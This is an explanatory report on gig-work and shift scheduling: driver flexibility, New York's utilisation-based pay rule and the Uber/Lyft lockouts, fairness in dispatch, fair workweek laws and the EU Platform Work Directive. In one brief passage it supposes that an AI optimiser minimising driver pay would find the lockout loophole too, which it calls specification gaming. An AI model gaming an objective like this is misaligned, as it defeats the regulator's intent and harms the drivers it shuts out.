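Drivers as a whole gained the equivalent of about 40 per cent of their pay from being free to choose their hours as they went, mostly because they could respond to unexpected events. The median driver would have needed a 54 per cent pay rise to agree to set each day's hours in advance.

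One of the four researchers worked for Uber, and another was a former employee who still held Uber stock options, although Uber had no right to change the findings. A bigger problem is that the sample consists of people who had chosen this kind of work, so the results may not apply to other workers. The comparison also makes ordinary jobs look more rigid than they are, because an employee with a sick child can usually call in sick. And it assumes that drivers had a good idea of what each hour would pay. That assumption is less plausible under dynamic pricing than it was in 2015, when pay rose and fell with a surge multiplier that drivers could see.

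Chen and colleagues also cite a survey in which Uber drivers gave flexibility as a reason for driving, often alongside another job. In an experiment they cite, most applicants for call-centre work would give up little pay for flexible hours, though a minority would give up a lot. The applicants strongly disliked schedules that the employer could change at will, mainly because they might have to work evenings and weekends. Drivers can therefore value flexibility while shop workers are harmed by unstable rosters, because both groups want to decide when their own hours change.

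Workers who want flexible hours can still be unhappy with other parts of the job. Binns and colleagues cite a survey of UK platform workers that found strong support for more labour rights and more say at work.

Flexibility and low pay are partly connected, however. Chen and colleagues point out that because Uber didn't cap the number of drivers, earnings in any hour depended on how little the last person to log on would accept. If the platform raises pay per trip, more people log on, and longer waits offset some of the increase. It is hard to guarantee an hourly wage while letting everybody work whenever they like.

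### Is the freedom to log on real control?

A driver who can start and stop when she likes has more control over her hours than most cashiers do. But she doesn't decide which trips she is offered or what they pay, and the platform can penalize her for declining them.

*Beyond Riding* (Hsieh, Regan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how platforms influence drivers' work. Drivers can lose access to the app if their passenger ratings fall too low. Badges, status programmes and cash prizes for completing challenges encourage them to keep driving after they would otherwise have stopped. In one Uber experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, drivers in Orange County, California, could earn 10 per cent more for three weeks, but only if they accepted at least 90 per cent of the trips they were offered. They could still log off whenever they wanted.

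Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". That could mean offering a driver a trip towards home at the end of her day, or learning that she accepts low offers when she is short of money and sending her more of them.

Defenders of the platforms can reply that every self-employed person works under constraints like these, since a market trader can't make customers appear either, and loses business by turning them away. Platforms also have a good reason to discourage refusals, because each one leaves a passenger waiting. But the trader sets her own prices and knows what her customers pay. An Uber driver in the UK sees her own pay for a trip but not the fare, and Uber forbids her to ask the passenger.

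A driver has real control over her work if she can refuse a trip and lose only that trip, but much less if she also loses a bonus, later offers or her account. Her freedom to refuse also depends on her finances. A student who drives on Saturdays can ignore a bad offer more easily than someone with a car loan and no other income.

A New York City law would bar Uber and Lyft from imposing the most severe penalty, removing a driver, without formal notice or an investigation. In BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026), the companies object that it would force them to keep drivers who endanger the public. A district court blocked the law, and according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*, unions have asked an appeals court to lift the block.

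### New York's pay rule and the lockouts

New York had already tried to make the companies pay for waiting. Since 2019 its Taxi and Limousine Commission has set a minimum payment for each trip:

minimum pay = (rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes) / U

U is the utilisation rate, the share of all drivers' logged-on time spent with a passenger. If drivers carry passengers half the time, U is 0.5 and the minimum doubles, so pay for the trip also covers the wait. The UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023) puts the resulting standard at $27.86 an hour, or $17.22 after expenses.

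The formula gives companies a reason to keep their drivers busy. According to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the commission expected companies to do this mainly by recruiting fewer drivers. Uber stopped taking new drivers in April 2023, largely because of the rule, according to the Press Herald. But the commission says the companies had kept adding drivers for many years without enough trips for them.

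The companies could raise U faster by shutting idle drivers out of the app. Suppose drivers are logged on for 1.9 million hours and carry passengers for 1 million of them, which makes U 52.6 per cent. If the companies shut idle drivers out for 50,000 of the remaining hours, U rises to 54.1 per cent, even though drivers carry no extra passengers. The drivers who are shut out are still waiting, but those hours are no longer included in the formula.

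The rule's threshold made a small rise like this very valuable. If the combined rate for the year was at least 53 per cent, the commission used a U of 58 per cent for the following year; otherwise it used the actual figure. At the original rates, a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid at least $23.00 with a U of 58 per cent. A combined rate of 52.9 per cent would have raised that minimum to $25.22, almost 10 per cent more, and raised the minimum on every other trip for a year.

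In the 12 months to April 2024, the actual utilisation rate was 53.3 per cent. In May, Uber began locking drivers out at random and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. The companies at first suggested they did this when demand was low. David Do, the commission's chair, said in remarks transcribed by citymeetings.nyc (2025) that the main purpose was to inflate the utilisation rate. The timing supports him, and the companies had also used lockouts in 2019. One full-time driver told the Press Herald that he used to make $300 to $400 a shift and was now making between $170 and a little over $200.

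AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of an objective while defeating its purpose. Company managers adopted the strategy here, but an optimiser told to minimise driver pay under the same formula would find it too. The commission wanted less unpaid waiting, but it could measure only the waiting inside the app.

The commission changed the rule in June 2025. Companies must now give drivers 72 hours' notice before locking them out for a day, similar to the notice New York requires for retail workers' schedules. Once drivers log on, companies must normally keep the app open to them for 16 hours. The commission also fixed U at 53.3 per cent for time-based pay, added a separate rate of 68.5 per cent for distance-based pay, and stopped updating the figures automatically. Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* reports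 that the new formula raised minimum pay by 5 per cent, but that the limits on lockouts mattered more to many of the city's 81,000 drivers.

With U fixed, companies can no longer reduce what they owe per trip by locking drivers out. They also can't reduce it by keeping drivers busy, so the new rule weakens their original incentive not to recruit too many. Lyft warned that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and leave more drivers idle. The commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence that they came true. The rule still lets companies bar drivers without notice for refusing too many trips.

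The city has a separate pay minimum for delivery workers, and the companies seem to have found a different loophole in it. Lebowitz (2026) reports in *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* that large delivery apps and middlemen are getting around the minimum.

### Can dispatch share the work more evenly?

A minimum payment per trip doesn't help a driver who gets few trips. Software that always picks the nearest driver can leave some people with very little work through no fault of their own. *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (2019) shows how this happens in simulated cities. A driver who drops a passenger on the outskirts has few riders nearby, so she stays there while drivers in the centre keep getting trips. The researchers tested a rule that also considers who has earned least so far that day. It narrowed the income gaps and could also raise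 average income by getting stranded drivers working again.

The trade-off is clearer in real delivery data. Nair and colleagues compared three methods on orders from a large Indian city with about 13,400 couriers a day. FoodMatch minimises delivery time. *FairFoody* (2022) evens out couriers' earnings over a longer period instead of trying to make each assignment fair. Work4Food, the researchers' own method, guarantees each courier a minimum income. The Gini score in the table measures inequality in income per logged-on hour, where 0 means everyone earns the same.

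| Method | Average delivery time | Gini score | Cost to the platform, compared with FoodMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodMatch | 15.91 minutes | 0.63 | – |
| FairFoody | 16.08 minutes | 0.09 | 41% higher |
| Work4Food | 16.68 minutes | 0.11 | 6% higher |

Customers would barely notice the difference, since the slowest method adds 46 seconds. FairFoody often sends a courier from further away, who rides to the restaurant while the kitchen is still cooking. The food therefore arrives almost as quickly, but the couriers do 41 per cent more work to deliver the same orders. In the simulation, the platform pays for that extra time. Real couriers typically earn a fee per order, so they would ride further for no extra pay.

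Work4Food avoids most of this by tracking how much work each courier is still owed. If the platform has guaranteed a courier three hours of paid work and she has done two, giving her another hour costs nothing extra, because the platform must pay her for it anyway. The software therefore favours couriers who are below their guarantee, and the platform makes up any shortfall in cash. Work4Food sets the hourly rate by dividing the minimum wage by the share of logged-on time for which there is work, much as New York's formula does.

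Evening out incomes doesn't always help the lowest earners. Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021), in *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, simulated shared rides using New York taxi records. They set the software to maximise total income minus a penalty for differences between drivers. With 200 drivers, the gaps shrank because incomes fell across the board, as drivers tended to get shorter and cheaper trips. With that many drivers, none of the objectives they tried paid the lowest earners more than the standard method did.

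Raman and colleagues suggest leaving the matching unchanged and redistributing income afterwards. Each driver keeps a set fraction of the day's income and pays the rest into a common pool, which the platform shares out among drivers. This costs the platform nothing, but the fraction has to be large enough that drivers still gain from taking trips. The scheme would also need the agreement of the high earners, or a platform willing to overrule them.

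A guaranteed income can limit who is allowed to work. Work4Food asks couriers how long they plan to stay and predicts how much work there will be for them. In one version, it turns away new arrivals when the predicted work is too little to meet the guarantee. A courier who had counted on working Friday evening could be locked out of the app, as New York's drivers were, although she would find out before she started.

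## What do fair workweek laws require, and have they worked?

A fair workweek law requires employers to publish schedules in advance and to give workers extra pay, known as predictability pay, for late changes. San Francisco began enforcing the first such law in the United States in 2015, and eight other cities and the state of Oregon have followed. Congress has considered similar bills but hasn't passed one.

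Predictability pay makes the employer bear part of the harm from late changes even when workers put up with them and stay.

### What the laws require

Most fair workweek laws require employers to give staff an estimate of the days and hours they can expect, then publish each schedule at least 14 days ahead. They also let workers refuse hours added after that deadline. If an employer moves a shift after the deadline, it typically owes the worker one extra hour's pay. Under most of these laws, employers must also offer new hours to current staff before hiring anyone else.

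The laws differ more in whom they cover and in what they charge for cancelled shifts and short rests. Schneider and Harknett set out the provisions of all ten:

| Place | Fully in force | Industries | Pay for a late cut or cancellation | Minimum rest, and pay for working sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2015 | Retail, food | 1–4 hours' pay | None |
| New York City, fast food | 2017 | Fast food | $20–$75 | 11 hours; $100 |
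| New York City, retail | 2017 | Retail | Late cuts banned | None |
| Seattle | 2018 | Retail, food | Half pay for lost hours | 10 hours; 1.5 times pay |
| Emeryville | 2018 | Retail, food | 1–4 hours' pay | 11 hours; 1.5 times pay |
| Oregon | 2019 | Retail, food, hospitality | Half pay for lost hours | 10 hours; 1.5 times pay |
| Philadelphia | 2021 | Retail, food, hospitality | Half pay for lost hours | 9 hours; $40 |
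| Chicago | 2021 | Seven, including health care and warehouses | 1 hour's pay, or half pay for lost hours within 24 hours of the shift | 10 hours; 1.25 times pay |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | Retail | Half pay for lost hours | 10 hours; 1.5 times pay |
| Evanston | 2024 | Six, including warehouses | 1–4 hours' pay | 11 hours; 1.5 times pay |
| Berkeley | 2024 | Seven, including health care and warehouses | 1–4 hours' pay | 11 hours; 1.5 times pay |

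New York's retail law is the odd one out. It asks for only 72 hours' notice, and it bans on-call shifts and late cuts in hours instead of putting a price on them, as Lambert, Henly and colleagues (2025) explain in *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?*

Size thresholds exclude many workers. Seattle's law applies to retail chains with at least 500 employees worldwide, Chicago's to those with 100 nationwide, and New York's to any retailer with 20 in the city. Two baristas on the same street can have different rights because only one works for a chain.

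Every city also lists changes for which the employer owes nothing. In Chicago, these include changes that don't reduce a worker's hours, if the worker agrees in writing beforehand. In Seattle, when someone calls in sick, a manager can message the whole staff and owes no extra pay to whoever volunteers. New York's fast-food law has the fewest exceptions, and workers get the premium for extra hours even if they wanted them. These exemptions make sense in principle, because a shop shouldn't be penalised for letting a student pick up a shift, but they also give managers a reason to describe changes they initiated as voluntary.

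Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for guaranteed hours for people on zero-hours and similar contracts, reasonable notice of shifts, and payment for late cancellations. In a timetable published in 2025, the government plans to bring these rights into force in 2027. Regulations will settle details such as the length of notice.

Construction is the latest US industry to get rules of this kind. New York's new law takes effect on December 8, 2026, according to *New York Enacts Construction Reporting Pay Act*, a summary by the law firm Littler. Construction employers will generally owe workers "scheduling pay" if they cancel a shift without enough notice and "reporting pay" if workers turn up and get fewer hours than they expected.

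### How predictability pay changes the optimiser's choice

Suppose a shop is considering a six-hour shift at $16 an hour, which costs $96 in wages. On a normal day the shift brings in well over that. On a slow day it brings in only $60, so the shop loses $36. The manager has to post the schedule two weeks ahead, before she knows which kind of day it will be.

Without a law, the manager posts the shift and cancels it if the day turns out slow. Under a rule like Seattle's, cancelling costs half the pay for six hours, or $48. Keeping the worker costs $36, so the manager keeps the worker, as the legislators intended.

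But the manager can also respond earlier, by not posting the shift at all. If the day turns out normal, she adds the shift late and pays one extra hour, or $16. Let p be the chance of a slow day. Posting the shift is cheaper when

36p < 16(1 − p), which means p < 16/52, or about 31%.

If the chance of a slow day is 20 per cent, posting the shift costs an average of $7.20 and waiting costs $12.80, so she posts it. At 40 per cent, posting costs $14.40 and waiting costs $9.60, so she leaves it off the schedule. Nobody loses a posted shift, but workers have fewer hours posted in advance and get more last-minute offers.

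This strategy works only if someone accepts the late shift. Suppose a normal day's shift earns the shop $60 more than it pays in wages, and the manager can fill it late only half the time. Waiting then costs her an average of $38 on normal days, and the threshold rises to 38/74, or about 51 per cent. A right to decline late shifts therefore protects the workers who use it, and the more freely they use it, the more shifts a manager has reason to post in advance.

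For a scheduling algorithm, the same law adds two terms to the objective function:

(w/2) × hours cut late + w × shifts added or moved late

where w is the hourly wage. The software has to choose the posted schedule while allowing for the cost of correcting it later. Mathematicians call this a two-stage problem with recourse.

Small differences in the rules can change whether the manager cancels this shift. In Chicago, she would cancel it two days ahead, when that costs $16, but not on the day itself, when it costs $48. New York's payments to fast food workers range from $20 to $75, and the smallest wouldn't stop her from cancelling.

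Half pay also does little for a worker sent home partway through a shift. In the earlier example, the shop gained $54 by sending a worker home four hours early. Under Seattle's rule, the shop would owe her $32 and still gain $22. She would be better off than without the law, but would still lose half her pay for those hours and the money she had spent on child care.

### Do workers get more notice?

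Employers might have started giving more notice even without a law, for example because they had bought better software. Researchers try to isolate the law's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the share of workers with two weeks' notice rises from 45 to 60 per cent in a city after its law takes effect, and from 50 to 52 per cent in similar cities with no law. The law's estimated effect is the 15-point rise minus the 2-point rise, or 13 percentage points.

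The two groups can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, but several years of data from before the law can show whether the groups had been changing by similar amounts.

The largest study of this kind is Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez's *Fair Workweek laws in the US* (2026). They used Shift Project surveys of 87,123 hourly workers at 217 large retail and food companies from 2017 to 2023 to examine the laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City (fast food only), Philadelphia and Chicago. The laws began at different times, so the researchers made a separate before-and-after comparison for each place and averaged the five. They also compared workers at the same employers, so differences between chains shouldn't distort the results.

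| Outcome | Before the laws | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | up 13 points |
| Worked a clopening in the past month | 45% | down 8 points |
| Employer changed a shift's timing | 65% | down 7 points |
| Employer cancelled a shift | 15% | down 3 points, not significant |
| Worked on call | 24% | down 1 point, not significant |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | down 0.4, not significant |

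The gain in notice is fairly secure. The estimate has a margin of error from about 7 to 19 points, and it stayed at 12 points when the researchers used a different statistical method. With that method, however, the fall in clopenings shrank to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on shift timing disappeared. The effect on cancelled shifts is also uncertain. Cancellations were rare to begin with, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a small rise.

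Store records also show that workers got more notice. Kwon and Raman studied Los Angeles, where the law covers retailers with at least 300 employees worldwide. They used scheduling data from seven chains, so their results don't depend on workers' memories. After the law, the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9 to 34.8 per cent, and average notice rose by 1.31 days.

Kwon and Raman report in an appendix that none of the seven retailers changed its scheduling algorithm in response to the law. The software already drafted schedules three to four weeks ahead, so the improvement came from what managers did with the drafts. The improvement grew gradually from the second month after the law began to about the fifteenth. Part-time workers gained less than full-time workers, perhaps because managers use part-timers to cover changes in demand, or because part-timers can't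 afford to turn down a shift added at short notice.

These results come from only 175 Los Angeles stores, all in large chains with compliance departments. The city's minimum wage increase three months after the law took effect probably doesn't explain the change, since the estimate barely moved when the researchers left out workers who had been earning the minimum.

A survey of 1,478 retail workers in California found even larger effects in Los Angeles. According to Schneider and Harknett's summary, the share of workers reporting less than two weeks' notice fell by 18 percentage points, cancelled shifts by 17, on-call work by 22 and clopenings by 32. The figure for notice is close to the one from store records. The figure for clopenings is hard to take at face value, because only 42 per cent of service workers nationally report working one in a month. The estimates are imprecise because the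 sample included few workers covered by the law.

The evidence from New York is contradictory. Schneider and colleagues found their largest effect there, a 25-point gain in the share of fast-food workers with two weeks' notice. But in a 2024 survey by Lambert and colleagues, only 31 per cent of New York's fast-food workers reported that much notice, and the gap between them and similar workers outside the city was under 5 points. If the 25-point gain and the 31 per cent share described the same people, only about 6 per cent would have had two weeks' notice before the law, unless notice had been getting shorter everywhere.

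The two surveys recruited different people at different times, which could account for much of the disagreement. Compliance may also have slipped, or chains may have extended their New York practices to nearby suburbs, which would shrink the gap that Lambert and colleagues measured. The 25-point gain is a weak basis for predicting what another city would achieve.

### Did workers' lives improve?

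Advance notice of schedules is useful mainly because it helps people do things like sleep, arrange child care and pay bills on time. Only two studies have tested whether the laws improved workers' wellbeing.

*Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, by Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, compared hourly workers in Seattle with workers at the same kinds of large companies in other cities, before Seattle's law and up to two years after it. Equitable Growth's *New study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gives the main results. Two weeks' notice became 11 percentage points more common, and late changes without extra pay became 13 points less common. The share of workers who slept well rose by 11 points, and the share who had suffered hardship, such as going hungry or falling behind on bills, fell by 10. Psychological distress didn't change.

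Those gains look large relative to the change in schedules. About 11 more workers in every 100 got two weeks' notice, and the number sleeping well rose by the same amount. Either nearly everyone who gained notice also began to sleep well, or other parts of the law helped too, or something besides the law was improving workers' sleep in Seattle.

The last possibility is the study's main weakness. In a June 2026 review, the Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence low because only one city in it had the law. If Seattle's rents or benefits changed at the same time, their effects would be mistaken for effects of scheduling. The department would raise the same objection to any study of one city, so the rating doesn't mean the researchers did poor work. The department also found no significant effect on happiness, whereas the researchers count greater happiness among the law's benefits.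 Studying more cities would help, but the later five-place study didn't report on sleep or hardship.

The second study compares workers within one city. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022) surveyed working parents in Emeryville, a small city next to Oakland, by text message every day. The law covered some of their employers but not others, so a change in local rents would have affected both groups of parents. The researchers also compared each parent with herself over time.

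Schneider and Harknett report that the law reduced the chance of a schedule change on any given day by 4 percentage points. If changes were as common there as in the earlier daily survey of parents, the law prevented almost a third of them. Parents had less trouble sleeping, though their mood didn't clearly improve. They worked about the same total hours over fewer, longer days, which reduces commuting but may mean getting home after a child's bedtime.

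Only 78 parents took part in the comparison over time, so none of these numbers is precise. But two quite different study designs showed better sleep, as did the Gap experiment, which involved no new law, so a modest benefit for sleep is likely. The evidence for a fall in hardship comes only from Seattle.

### Do employers cut hours or hire fewer people?

Business groups have predicted serious side effects. The Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce called predictive scheduling "restrictive scheduling". When Colorado considered a law in 2023, its restaurant association said that 92 per cent of restaurants would probably cut employees' hours and 95 per cent would probably stop hiring people who need flexible schedules, such as students and single parents. An opponent's survey of its own members is weak evidence of what they would do, but the fear of shorter hours has some basis, since the manager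 in the worked example posts fewer shifts whenever the chance of a slow day is above 31 per cent.

The strongest evidence for this fear comes from Yelowitz (2022), who used a large government survey to compare retail, food and hospitality workers in four places with these laws (San Francisco, Seattle, Oregon and New York City) with workers in the same industries elsewhere in California, Washington and New York State. Part-time work rose by 9 percentage points, mostly among people who wanted full-time jobs.

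The survey doesn't record whether a law covers someone's employer, and Yelowitz had to assume that people work in the city where they live. Mixing up covered and uncovered workers usually hides an effect instead of creating one, so this is a weak reason to dismiss his result, though critics often cite it. The size of the effect is a bigger problem. If the laws covered half the workers he counted, part-time work among those covered would have had to rise by about 18 percentage points. Moving that many people from 40 hours a week to 25 would cut covered workers' average week by 2.7 hours.

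Schneider and colleagues surveyed only workers at covered firms, and their margin of error runs from a loss of 1.8 hours to a gain of one hour. They studied a different set of cities from Yelowitz, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But Kwon and Raman also found no loss of hours and no rise in part-time work in Los Angeles. Yelowitz's method may explain the difference, because comparing places whose laws start at different times can bias the estimates, a problem researchers have only recently learned to correct. A small loss of hours remains possible, and losing even one hour a week would cost someone earning $16 an hour about $830 a year.

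The laws haven't clearly increased hours either, although they require employers to offer extra shifts to current staff first. In Los Angeles, an employer has to post an offer for only 72 hours before hiring someone new. Employees have 48 hours to accept in writing, so a worker with two days off could miss the offer.

Total employment does not seem to have fallen. Pickens and Sojourner (2026), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, compared fast-food jobs in New York City with fast-food jobs in other counties and with jobs in other industries in the city, and found no loss. The Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* (2025) suggests a reason. A penalty for cutting shifts encourages managers to schedule fewer people, while a penalty for adding shifts encourages them to schedule more. These effects don't necessarily cancel out. In the worked example,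 the outcome depends on how likely a slow day is and how easily the manager can find someone at short notice. Another possible reason employment didn't fall is that many restaurants ignored the law.

Fair workweek laws can also change who gets the jobs, even if total employment stays the same. Gruber (2026) studied Oregon's law using employment records and census surveys, comparing covered industries with others in the state and with the same industries in other states. Overall employment and hours didn't change. But in some of her models, men's employment, hours and earnings in grocery and food service rose slightly while women's fell, especially among new hires.

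One proposed explanation is that managers see men as more reliable once late changes become expensive. Another is that men are more willing to tolerate illegal last-minute changes. Nobody has tested either explanation, and the result doesn't appear in all of Gruber's models. It still deserves follow-up, because mothers who struggle to arrange child care are among the people these laws are meant to help, and a law that made employers less willing to hire them would defeat that purpose.

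An earlier version of Kwon and Raman's paper found 12 per cent fewer new hires in Philadelphia after the law, which first took effect in April 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Kwon and Raman dropped Philadelphia and Chicago from the published version after reviewers objected that the pandemic could have distorted the results. Even if the law did reduce hiring, that wouldn't necessarily be bad news. Shops need fewer new people if current staff get extra hours first, and total hours in the study didn't fall, though people looking for a first job would lose out.

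### Why schedules still change from week to week

A worker can know her shifts two weeks ahead and still work 15 hours one week and 32 the next, at different times of day. Kwon and Raman found that the Los Angeles law didn't make start times or weekly hours more consistent. The earlier analysis of Chicago and Philadelphia found no improvement either.

This is what we would expect from the optimisation problem. Employers owe predictability pay for changes made after a schedule is posted, so a schedule that varies erratically from week to week costs them nothing extra as long as it is posted on time. To make hours steadier, a law would have to penalise or limit changes from one week to the next.

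Since 2021, New York City has required fast-food employers to give each worker a regular schedule and not to cut her hours by more than 15 per cent without her consent or a genuine economic reason. None of the evaluations isolates the effect of this rule. It may lead employers to start workers on fewer hours, because reducing hours later is difficult.

For a worker who needs to plan child care or a second job, the lack of consistent hours may matter more than a few extra days' notice. But some workers prefer variable hours, so a waivable right to regular hours would suit more people than a ban on variation, as long as managers don't pressure anyone to waive it.

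### Do employers comply?

Lambert and colleagues surveyed 1,781 retail and food workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York, and asked them to mark their workplace on a map. This let the researchers compare workers inside the city limits, where the laws apply, with similar workers just outside.

| What workers reported | Covered by a law | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| As much notice as the local law requires | 54% | 42% |
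| Extra pay for added or changed hours | 60% | 38% |
| Extra pay for staying late | 59% | 41% |
| Extra pay for working after a short rest | 63% | 50% |
| Current staff offered hours before new hires | 56% | 52% |
| Some pay for a cancelled regular shift | 72% | 70% |
| Part pay when sent home early | 32% | 31% |

The first four differences are statistically significant and the last three aren't. The laws seem to have made employers more likely to pay for extra work at short notice, but not for work they take away, which is the change workers lose most from.

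The study had no data from before the laws, so some of these gaps may predate them. Adjusting for differences between workers shrank the gap in notice by about half and left it only marginally significant. Oddly, 70 per cent of workers not covered by such a law said they had received money for a cancelled shift, so some may have misunderstood the question. Even so, the answers of covered workers alone show that employers often break the rules. About two in five who stayed late at a manager's request got no extra pay.

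Poor compliance changes the optimiser's calculation. In the worked example, the shop kept the worker on a slow day because cancelling the shift would cost $48 and keeping the worker would cost $36. If the manager expects to pay the $48 only 72 per cent of the time, the expected cost of cancelling falls to about $35, and cancelling becomes the cheaper choice again.

Some violations are honest mistakes. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* draws on interviews with managers at 139 worksites in Seattle between 2017 and 2022. Several wrongly thought they could comply by posting two weekly schedules at a time, even though the first began only a few days later. Managers also commonly believed, contrary to every one of the city laws, that they owed workers nothing if they asked for volunteers to go home early.

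Other violations are harder to fix with training. Fair workweek laws give workers the right to refuse late changes, and covered workers were more likely than others to do so. But eight in ten of those who had recently refused a request reported at least one bad consequence, such as losing hours or getting harder tasks. A manager who favors the people who helped out last Friday may not think of this as retaliation. If refusing a shift this week means fewer hours next month, a worker's consent to a schedule change is weak evidence that they wanted it.

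Cities mostly wait for workers to complain. Equitable Growth's *How Are Workers Experiencing Fair Workweek Laws?* reports that labour enforcement offices are chronically underfunded and lack the staff to investigate without a complaint. Workers need to know the law and have the courage to complain, and the reward can be small. In Los Angeles, a worker must first notify her employer in writing, and the employer then has 15 days to fix the violation before she can file a complaint. A shop that pays the missing $16 only when a worker asks for it therefore pays no more than it would by always complying, and it saves money whenever a worker doesn't ask. Fines of up to $500 per violation do little to deter employers who can avoid them this way.

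Enforcement has been expensive for some employers in New York City. In December 2025 the city announced a $38 million settlement with Starbucks, the largest worker-protection settlement in its history. In 2022, Chipotle had agreed to pay $20 million to about 13,000 workers, or roughly $1,500 each. Both settlements followed multi-year investigations of many locations. Schneider and colleagues suggest that strong enforcement may explain why they found the largest improvements in New York. The settlements came too late to be the reason, because the New York data cover only about three years after the law began in 2017. Employers may have been reacting to the investigations, or to a law with fewer exceptions.

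Software could make compliance much easier to check, since the scheduling system already records every change and when it was made. In the Seattle interviews, companies were most likely to keep complying when they had set up their scheduling and payroll systems to monitor compliance automatically, so that it continued when managers changed. Such a system can add the premium to a worker's pay as soon as a manager moves her shift, but it still relies on the manager to record who asked for the change.

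## What must employers and platforms disclose, review and justify?

Fair workweek laws make employers pay workers extra for late schedule changes but let them produce the schedule however they like. Other laws regulate the decision system itself. They may require a company to tell workers what its software does, explain particular decisions, or have a person make the most serious ones.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work at a customer's request, such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps, but not a supermarket that uses software to write its rota.

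The directive applies to software that "takes or supports" decisions about people's access to jobs, their pay, their working time or their accounts. A platform therefore can't escape the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests.

### What platforms must tell workers

A platform must disclose the kinds of decisions its software makes, the main parameters it uses and their relative importance, including how a worker's data and behaviour affect the result. It must also state the grounds on which it restricts accounts or refuses to pay for work.

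| Who receives the information | How much | When |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A summary of the systems used in recruitment | Before recruitment starts |
| Workers, including the self-employed | A summary of the systems that directly affect them, and full details if they ask | By the first working day, before changes to working conditions, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full details | Before the platform uses the system, before changes, and on request |
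| National authorities | Full details | On request |

The directive bans some uses of data altogether. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about workers who are neither working nor offering to work. They also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer traits such as illness or migration status.

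The list doesn't mention money, and nothing on it clearly forbids a platform from sending a driver more low-paying offers when her past responses suggest she will take them. General data protection law might limit this. The platform would have to disclose that her past responses affect her offers, at least if those responses are one of the main parameters.

### Explanations, reviews and human decisions

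Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision the software makes or supports, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform. This right also covers "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", according to the preamble to the European Union directive. The European Trade Union Confederation's guide, *Interpreting the Platform Work Directive* (2026), gives the example of shadow-banning, where a platform stops offering someone work without telling them.

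This wording suits dispatch, where a single decision rarely does a worker much harm. If the software matches drivers to riders every five seconds, a driver who waits half an hour for an offer has been passed over 360 times, and the wording lets her ask about the whole half-hour.

A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The directive's preamble defines a restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including their access to assignments. On that reading, a person would have to decide on lockouts like those Uber and Lyft used in New York. A low ranking can also leave a courier with hardly any orders. Nobody could approve every match by hand, but the directive doesn't specify when a low ranking becomes a restriction.

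A worker who disagrees with a decision can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making the decision, or pay compensation if it can't. The correction can therefore fall due before the reply. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it must correct any infringement by 15 March but has until 24 March to reply.

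At least every two years, platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. The staff responsible must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. ETUC describes this as "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which people monitor the system and step in when necessary, perhaps after checking a sample of decisions.

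Platforms that break the rules on data, disclosure or review risk fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. These are the limits in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Employees get more protection than the self-employed

Platforms must assess whether their automated systems put employees at risk of accidents, stress or physical strain, and take steps to prevent these harms. They also must not use the systems to put "undue pressure" on employees. A delivery target that a cyclist can meet only by running red lights would presumably break this rule.

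Platforms must inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing an automated system. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. But the platform can go ahead even if the representatives object.

Self-employed couriers face the same traffic as employed ones but have no right to the risk assessment or the consultation. Some also have no right to a review under the directive, because a separate EU regulation covers those who count as "business users".

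Much therefore depends on who counts as an employee. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts are enough. A fixed list of criteria would make it clearer to companies and workers who qualifies, but ETUC argues that official guidance can provide this clarity without a list, and that platforms could cheaply redesign their apps to get around a list. The New York lockouts suggest this worry is realistic.

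### Most countries missed the deadline

A directive requires governments to change national law, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their government has done so. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to implement this one. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reported for EUobserver that the other 23 had missed it. Haász (2026), summarising EUobserver's findings for a Hungarian news site, names the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten of the others had finished consultations or published plans.

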